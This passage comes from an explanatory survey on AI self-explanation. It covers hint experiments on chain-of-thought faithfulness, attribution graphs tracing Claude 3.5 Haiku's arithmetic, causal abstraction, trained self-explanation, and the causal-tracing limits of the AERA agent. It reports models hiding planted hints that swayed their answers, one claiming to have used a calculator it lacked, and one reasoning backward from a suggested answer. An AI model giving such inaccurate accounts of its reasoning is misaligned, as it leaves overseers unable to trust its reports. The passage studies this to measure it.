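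Researchers have therefore relied on reruns. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut their chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. This suggests that the answer did not depend entirely on the written steps. As with the arm, though, there may have been a backup. A model may have used the written steps in the original run and reached the answer another way when they were disrupted.

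Other experiments plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it. This is the test of an uncited factor, with the factor chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that when training with rewards led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

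Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose trained parameters are publicly available, the newest from early 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Ask a model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

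Across 498 questions, the five hints that consist of added text influenced 10,276 answers. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely did.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
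| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The increase therefore doesn't show that the model became more faithful.

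The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Young also used a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models then judged the remaining cases. By this method, the models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. A model can mention the professor, claim to work out the answer independently, and still choose the professor's answer. Readers of a disclosure rate therefore need to know whether it counts mentions of the hint or admissions that the model relied on it.

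Young's method may also count some answers as influenced by the hint when they were not. Young asked each question only once without a hint and turned off random sampling, but hosted models can still vary between runs. Suppose that 6% of answers would change on a second try without any hint, split evenly among the other three options. Of the 5,976 runs with each hint, about 120 would then end up at the hinted answer by chance. That would be 18% of the answers counted as influenced for the hint about an earlier conversation, but less than 4% for the stolen answer key. The model would be right not to mention the hint in those runs, so part of the low rate in the first row could be an artefact. Repeating the questions without the hint would show how much.

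Someone who reads only the final answers misses most mentions of the hint. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognised. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them, so the final answers may have left out the hint because they were short.

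Planted hints are artificial, and models may treat different kinds of hint differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models generally did better than other models on such tests, but their chains of thought were still not always faithful.

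### Tracing an answer through the model

All these experiments infer the decision process from behaviour. To look at it more directly, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrived at particular outputs. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to an output. They build and test one as follows:

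1. They train a replacement model in which 30 million features do the work of the original model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
2. For a given prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. They also add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
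3. Starting from the output word, a program works out how much each active feature contributed to it, then what contributed to those features, and so on back to the prompt.
4. The program removes weak contributions, and the researchers group features with related meanings.
5. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

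The reply describes a correct way to add and would convince most readers, but it leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that is not in the graph. The graph is incomplete, so the model may also carry the 1 in a step the method misses. Still, there is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. In a list of references, the same feature for 6 + 9 helps the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

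Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training shaped the model's internal method of adding because that method gave right answers, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its explanation can therefore match what people usually write about addition without drawing on what the model has just done.

People can also misreport why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing their own thinking. The sincerity and fluency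 of an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it matches the decision process, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

A model's written reasoning can match the computation behind its answer in one case and not in another. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its chain of thought indicated. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but in one example it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

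In another example, the problem required multiplying this cosine by 5, and the prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. It had chained backward from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it, then presented that value as a step in calculating the answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently led to those instead. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer. These results support what the graph shows without relying on the replacement model.

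Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The graphs also describe a replacement model. Its features imitate the original model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, but it may produce similar activity by a different mechanism. The same disturbance has fairly similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects differ more in later layers.

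Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows information passing from that option to the answer but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the cosine example, the graph doesn't show why the model used the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis until interventions in the original model support it.

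### A worked interchange

Causal abstraction defines precisely when a simple explanation matches a complicated system. The explanation is written as a small causal model whose variables each correspond to some part of the system's internal state. It is correct at this level if changing a variable in the model always leads to the same output as changing the matching part of the system. An interchange tests this by taking a variable's value from the run on one input and inserting it into the run on another.

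Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence that asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, and it answered "Austin". A natural explanation has two steps:

- state = the state that contains the city;
- answer = the capital of that state.

For Dallas, the state is Texas and the answer is Austin. For Oakland, the state is California and the answer is Sacramento. The interchange goes as follows:

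1. Run the explanation on Dallas, but set the state to the value from the Oakland run, California. The second step now gives Sacramento.
2. Find the features for Texas in the model's run on Dallas and the features for California in its run on Oakland.
3. Run the model on Dallas again, suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones.
4. Compare the outputs. The model also answers "Sacramento", so the explanation passes.

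If the model had still answered "Austin", it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin without using the state, or the researchers might have missed some of the features that represent Texas. The model passed the test, which shows that it has an internal representation that works like the variable "state" and affects the answer. If the model had reported that it first identified Texas and then recalled its capital, this result would support the report much better than the correct answer does.

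The two steps may not be the whole explanation, because the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which the small model leaves out. The test was also only an approximate interchange, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features. When they replaced Texas with places that were not US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the output. To establish a causal abstraction, they would need matching results across many pairs of cities, including interchanges of the city itself.

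### Training models to explain themselves

Language models may explain themselves more faithfully if their training rewards accurate explanations as well as plausible ones. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), some researchers think that models have privileged access to their internal states, while others think that a model may only be good at learning patterns in its own behaviour, which an outsider could learn too. Li and colleagues tested this by training different models to explain the same one. A model with privileged access should explain itself better than another model can.

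They first ran two experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to measure what changed its output. In one, they gave it the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its prediction changed, for example from France to Italy. In the other, they added a hint to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed the answer. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to predict these results. The table shows how often each copy correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

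| Model giving the explanation | Replaced internal activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint did so in about half of them. Training improved its predictions greatly, and it did better than Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of training. This is good evidence that a network can learn to describe what influences its output, and that it has some advantage in describing itself.

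The advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe which inputs activate the features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 when describing those of Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, which was not significantly different from Llama-3.1-8B's own score. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. A model with similar internal activity can therefore explain another model about as well as that model explains itself, while a more powerful but less similar model may do worse.

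Training also changes the copy that gives the explanation, but not the model it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. If someone used the trained copy to answer questions, its explanations would describe the original model and might not apply to its own decisions.

The questions were also much narrower than "why did you do that?" because the model didn't have to find the important factor among thousands. It only had to predict what would happen without a hint or piece of internal activity that someone had already chosen. Even in the easier task, about one prediction in six was wrong. The judge can test a hint by removing it and running the original model again. Trained explanations are more useful when the experiment would be slow or expensive, but Li and colleagues recommend checking them with more rigorous methods whenever the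 stakes are high.

### Can neural networks explain themselves?

Rörbeck wrote in 2022 that neural networks could at best be interpretable, meaning that people could work out which patterns in the input led to the output. He argued that no network could yet produce valid explanations of its own operation from scratch, by which he meant explanations the system could support with arguments that refer to causes. He also claimed that nobody could derive a significant causal chain from a network or get it to give a reason for a prediction.

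The claim about causal chains no longer holds. Lindsey and colleagues found the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and confirmed it by changing the model's internal state. This is still interpretation by Rörbeck's definition, because people found and confirmed the chain. But networks can also give reasons themselves. In Young's experiment, Claude judged that the models had acknowledged the hint more than two-thirds of the time when it changed their answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a faithful account of how it found a square root.

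How much of the claim is still true depends on what "valid" and "from scratch" mean. Qwen3-8B needed training on the results of outside experiments before it could predict what influenced it, and it gave no reasons for its predictions. The models in Young's study gave reasons without such training, but they left out the hint often enough that a reader could not rely on any single report. So neural networks can explain some of their decisions, but nobody can tell from the text alone which explanations are faithful.

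AERA has an advantage because a judge can compare its reports with a record of its inferences. If it learns to answer questions without a person's help, experimenters should test its answers the same way they test a language model's. For example, they could change the subgoal from 0 to 5, then check that the hand moves by −20 and that AERA explains the move by saying it wanted the hand at 5.

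## Limits set by scale, time and changing knowledge

An agent can follow the tracing procedure correctly and still explain an event badly. The search may be too large to finish, or the agent may have deleted the model it acted on. It may also have started from false information from its cameras and microphones.

### Searching for causes

If every effect has 5 candidate causes and the agent traces 6 steps back, it has 5⁶ = 15,625 chains to consider. At 10 steps, it has almost 10 million. If each chain takes a millisecond to check, the 6-step trace takes about 16 seconds and the 10-step trace nearly three hours, both much longer than the 100 milliseconds between the simulated arm's actions.

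Many of these chains overlap, so the agent can save work by storing each possible cause only once. If there are only 40 possible facts at each step, it has to check at most 755 links to cover all 15,625 chains. But this only finds individual causes. The agent may also need a set of compatible causes that together explain everything it observed, and 30 hypotheses have over a billion subsets.

Bylander and colleagues (1991), in *The computational complexity of abduction*, proved that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from incompatible hypotheses, hypotheses that cancel each other's effects, and the demand for the most plausible combination.

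Bylander and colleagues also found a restricted class of problems that a program can solve quickly. The hypotheses must not conflict with or cancel one another, and no two can be equally plausible. The program starts with all the hypotheses and checks them from least to most plausible, dropping each one that the remaining hypotheses make unnecessary. For example, suppose the hand is empty and the motor is hot. A gripper fault would explain both, a slip would explain the empty hand, and a heavy load would explain the heat. If the fault is the least plausible, the program drops it first and keeps the other two. If a slip and a heavy load could not occur together, the method would fail because its starting set would contain a contradiction.

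Later work found few other easy cases. According to *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable*, a fast general method essentially requires a language that cannot express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses, but AERA's language can express both. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* considers problems in which the reasoner may assume that something was absent as well as present. It concludes that, unless all NP problems are easy, the only easy languages are those that can express little more than that two facts always agree or always differ. A rule that a release empties the hand expresses more than this, because the hand can also be empty without a release.

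Finding one explanation can be much easier than answering other questions about the same event. In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) cite a 1990 result about certain problems with simple if-then rules. Finding some explanation is easy in these problems, but finding one that includes a particular fact, such as a worn cable, is NP-hard. They add that determining whether two sufficiently different explanations exist is NP-hard even if every rule has a single condition. An agent may therefore find one cause quickly but take far too long to check for a very different one. These results concern the hardest cases, so many everyday questions may still be easy.

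### What pruning gives up

Agents cope with large searches by pruning, or dropping some branches before reaching their ends. AERA ignores facts whose likelihood is below a threshold, and Nivel and colleagues note that raising this threshold limits the depth of chaining. If every link multiplies the likelihood by 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the chain ends after six links, so the agent can't find a cause seven steps back even if there is strong evidence for it.

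Pruning can also remove a cause before the agent has seen the evidence for it. In the earlier example of the failed grab, a gripper fault had a probability of 13% until the finger sensor's reading raised it to 87%. An agent that dropped every candidate below 20% would have ruled out the fault before checking the sensor.

In *From Events to Reasoning*, Lyu and Wang (2026) report a case in which a search limit kept a system from finding answers it could otherwise have found. Their Event Reasoning System (ERS) combines small rules to answer questions from a graph of recorded facts. It works towards a goal instead of tracing an event to its causes, but it also has to choose among many rules. In one test, ERS answered 18 of the 24 questions that had an answer supported by the facts, and correctly gave no answer to the 24 that did not.

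ERS had missed the other six because it could check only eight candidate rules each time it looked for missing knowledge. When Lyu and Wang raised the limit to 64, ERS answered all six, so it already had the necessary rules. They did not measure how much more time or computation the larger search took. When ERS missed an answer, it gave no answer because it accepts only fully supported conclusions. An agent that always names its most probable remaining candidate would have named a wrong cause instead, and its answer would not have shown that the search had stopped early.

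Looking further ahead can avoid wasted steps, but the work of looking ahead can grow exponentially with the number of steps. On eight solvable tasks, ERS carried out 94 operations without lookahead and 56 when it looked 16 steps ahead, and irrelevant operations fell from 32 to 0. These counts exclude the work of looking ahead.

### Confidence in a long chain

Suppose a trace has ten links, and each has a 0.9 probability of correctly identifying what produced the next event. If the links are independent, the probability that the whole chain is correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A listener may therefore find every step convincing and still be wrong to believe the whole chain. Explanations that stop at nearer causes are more reliable, since the first three links back are all correct about 73% of the time. An agent could give its confidence at several points along the chain instead of a single figure.

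The result can change completely if the links are not independent. Three examples, all with links that are right 90% of the time, show how much:

- If all ten links depend on one camera and only a camera fault can make them wrong, they are right or wrong together. The chain is right 90% of the time.
- If exactly one link is wrong on every occasion, and each is wrong equally often, the chain is never right.
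- If the camera is well adjusted 90% of the time, each link might be right 98% of the time on those occasions and 18% of the time otherwise. The chain is then right about 74% of the time.

To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know how often links fail together, as well as the ten separate probabilities. An agent with 1,000 models has 499,500 pairs to track.

AERA treats dependence in two ways. It multiplies the reliabilities of the models in a chain, which is correct if they fail independently. But it gives a composite state the likelihood of its least likely fact. A state made up of three facts, each with likelihood 0.9, therefore also gets 0.9, which is right only if their errors always coincide. A chain that includes both models and composite states mixes the two assumptions, so its final likelihood is useful for setting priorities but hard to interpret as a probability.

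### Feedback loops

Suppose a controller speeds up the gripper's motor when the grip pressure is low and slows it down when the pressure is high. Someone asks why the pressure is low. It is low because the motor slowed down, which happened because the pressure was high, and the pressure was high because the motor had sped up in response to low pressure. The trace is now back at the variable it started from, and an agent that ignored time would repeat this loop forever or report that low pressure caused itself.

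Adding times to the events turns the loop into an ordinary chain. The low pressure at 400 ms came from the slow motor at 300 ms, which responded to the high pressure at 200 ms. That pressure came from the fast motor at 100 ms, which responded to the low pressure at 0 ms. AERA's backward guards subtract the delay at each step, so its traces always go back in time.

A causal chain traced backward through a feedback loop may have no natural end. After an hour at 100 ms per step, it has 36,000 steps. In loops where disturbances fade, the agent can ignore events that are far enough back. For example, if each cycle halves a disturbance, less than 0.1% of it remains after ten cycles. If disturbances don't fade, the agent has to look for an event outside the loop that started the oscillation, such as someone bumping a robot's gripper.

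The agent also has to record events often enough to see their order. If a loop takes 10 ms and the agent records only every 100 ms, the pressure and the motor speed seem to change together. Nivel and colleagues say that AERA proposes causes using the heuristic that "time precedence indicates causality". When inputs overlap in time, it combines them into a composite state. Here it might learn that a certain pressure and motor speed occur together, but not a model that leads from one to the other.

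Adding times does not prevent circular reasoning. Suppose a sphere is missing and nobody saw what happened. The agent concludes that the sphere slipped because there was oil on it, and that there was oil on it because it slipped. Each belief supports the other, but there is no evidence for either. Lyu and Wang rule this out by requiring every accepted conclusion to lead back to independently supported premises. The argument graphs that Eberding and colleagues use for planning also cannot contain cycles.

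### Models that have changed since the agent acted

After the failed grab in Sheikhlar's alignment experiment, OpenAERA added a condition that predicts failure when the hand is out of line with the block. If someone asks a week later why the arm made that attempt, the agent can't answer faithfully from its current models, because they predict that the attempt would fail. It needs the model as it was before the failure.

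AERA may no longer have a model it needs for an explanation. When it stops using an unreliable model, it keeps checking the model's predictions in case its reliability recovers, but deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold. To save resources, AERA can also delete models it has not used for a long time. These may include accurate models of rare events, such as a cable wearing through, and the agent would need those models to explain an unusual failure.

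Each time a model makes a prediction, AERA creates an entry that refers to the model, its input and its output. If AERA later deletes the model, a stored entry would still show that some model produced the prediction, but not the model's content. A versioned record solves this by saving a dated copy of every model before the agent changes or deletes it. The agent can use the old version to explain why it acted and the current one to say whether it would do so again. These copies take up little space compared with a full log of inferences, which would fill 8.6 gigabytes a day at 1,000 inferences per second and 100 bytes each.

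The agent also has to know which of its present beliefs depend on something it has since rejected. ERS handles this with recorded justifications, a method that Lyu and Wang take from older programs called truth maintenance systems. Every conclusion is stored with the premises and the rule that produced it. In one of their examples, ERS works out how long a company's customers take to pay:

1. The company is owed 40 at the start of the year and 60 at the end, so the average is 50.
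2. Its revenue for the year is 500, and 50/500 = 0.1.
3. Multiplying by 365 days gives 36.5 days.

If the company corrected its revenue to 400, ERS would have to recalculate the second and third steps, which gives about 45.6 days, but could keep the average of 50. ERS also keeps any conclusion that has a second justification that does not depend on the changed fact. It distinguishes a withdrawn premise from a disproved one. If the company withdrew its revenue figure without replacing it, the result of 36.5 days would lose its support but would not have been disproved.

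ERS passed all six of Lyu and Wang's tests of changing facts, which included a corrected number, a withdrawn premise and a premise that arrived late. The rules stayed the same, so the tests don't show what happens when an agent revises its models. Lyu and Wang also caution that the audit kept copies of earlier states outside ERS, so it does not confirm that ERS can manage a long-term history itself. The tests are therefore not evidence that ERS can explain conclusions it has since changed.

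### Errors in perception

AERA reasons with symbols such as "sphere" and "position 0", which it gets from other programs. These can include separate systems for vision and speech recognition. Suppose a neural network in the camera system mistakes a reflection for a sphere at position 0. The arm moves to that position, and the agent traces the move to its belief about the sphere and then to the camera system's output. The trace ends there, as it would if the sphere were real. It accurately describes the agent's reasoning but doesn't explain why the camera system made the mistake.

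ERS has the same limit. Lyu and Wang acknowledge that its checks cannot detect a misinterpretation that already looks like a valid fact, unless other evidence contradicts it. They entered the facts for their tests by hand, so they did not measure how often this would happen with a real camera or microphone. In AERA, a chain starts with a likelihood of 1 for anything that comes from the senses. Even if the recognizer identified a sphere with only 60% confidence, this doubt would not lower the likelihood of the agent's conclusions.

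The agent can sometimes extend the chain by one step. Nivel and colleagues want AERA to model its own devices so that it can recognize when they fail. It might learn, for example, that when the sun is low, the camera reports spheres that are not there. It could then give the sunlight as the cause of the false report. To find out why sunlight causes the network to make this error, someone would have to examine the network itself, for instance with attribution graphs.

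The agent's vocabulary also limits the causes it can name. If it has symbols for shape, colour and size but none for wetness, it can't learn that wet spheres slip. If most of the wet spheres are blue, it may report colour as the cause. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes because it learns only from what it can observe.

### How much AERA has demonstrated

AERA's most ambitious published demonstration is a simulated interview. Two people talked in a kind of video call, each seeing the other as an animated figure, with a table of objects between them. An AERA system called S1 received their words, tone of voice and movements, and then took the place of either the interviewer or the interviewee.

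| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | asking someone to move coloured cubes and spheres, or moving them on request | asking and answering questions about recycling |
| Language | a few fixed sentence patterns | 100 words and no grammar supplied |
| Observation | about 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | about 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors reported afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 started with commands such as grab and release, models of what some of them do, and goals such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". In the first experiment, it learned to move an object by grabbing it and then moving its hand, or by asking the other person to move it. It also learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and to work out what "it" referred to. In the second, it learned to put words in the right order, take turns and give suitable answers. When the interviewee deliberately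 spoke for too long, S1 interrupted. It had not seen this situation before, but it predicted that the interview would run over time.

This is good evidence that AERA can learn many small models from observation and use them together in real time, but weaker evidence that it performed without errors. The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and in the second, S1 talked to one of the people it had observed. The researchers looked for errors by watching the videos. Their statistical analysis compared the timing and order of behaviour, not whether the answers were right. A filter removed every word outside the permitted 100 because the speech recognizer made so many mistakes, so S1 did not have to deal with ordinary speech.

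The interview also did not test explanation. Nivel and colleagues give the reason for the interruption themselves and do not describe anyone asking S1 for it. A correct answer about recycling does not show that S1 could explain the process either, because S1 could have learned which words follow a question about glass without a model of how glass melts.

The second experiment needed about 480 times as much observation as the first, which Nivel and colleagues attribute mainly to its more complex sentences. Two experiments are too few to show how learning time grows, and they do not report how long backward chaining takes as the number of models increases. They say the work was too recent for them to claim that AERA scales to larger problems. The evaluation section of OpenAERA's incomplete publication list includes two papers from 2014 on learning language and communication, but no later title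 in that section mentions a larger demonstration.

The arm tasks are smaller still. Rörbeck's example has one hand and two objects, and Sheikhlar's arm learned to grasp a handful of simple shapes. These examples show how the models work and how a person can follow them, but they hardly test the search. In Rörbeck's example, very few models could explain the same effect, whereas a robot in a busy workshop might have dozens of candidate models for every dropped object. To test AERA under those conditions, researchers could plant known causes in increasingly complex simulations and measure how often and how quickly it finds them.
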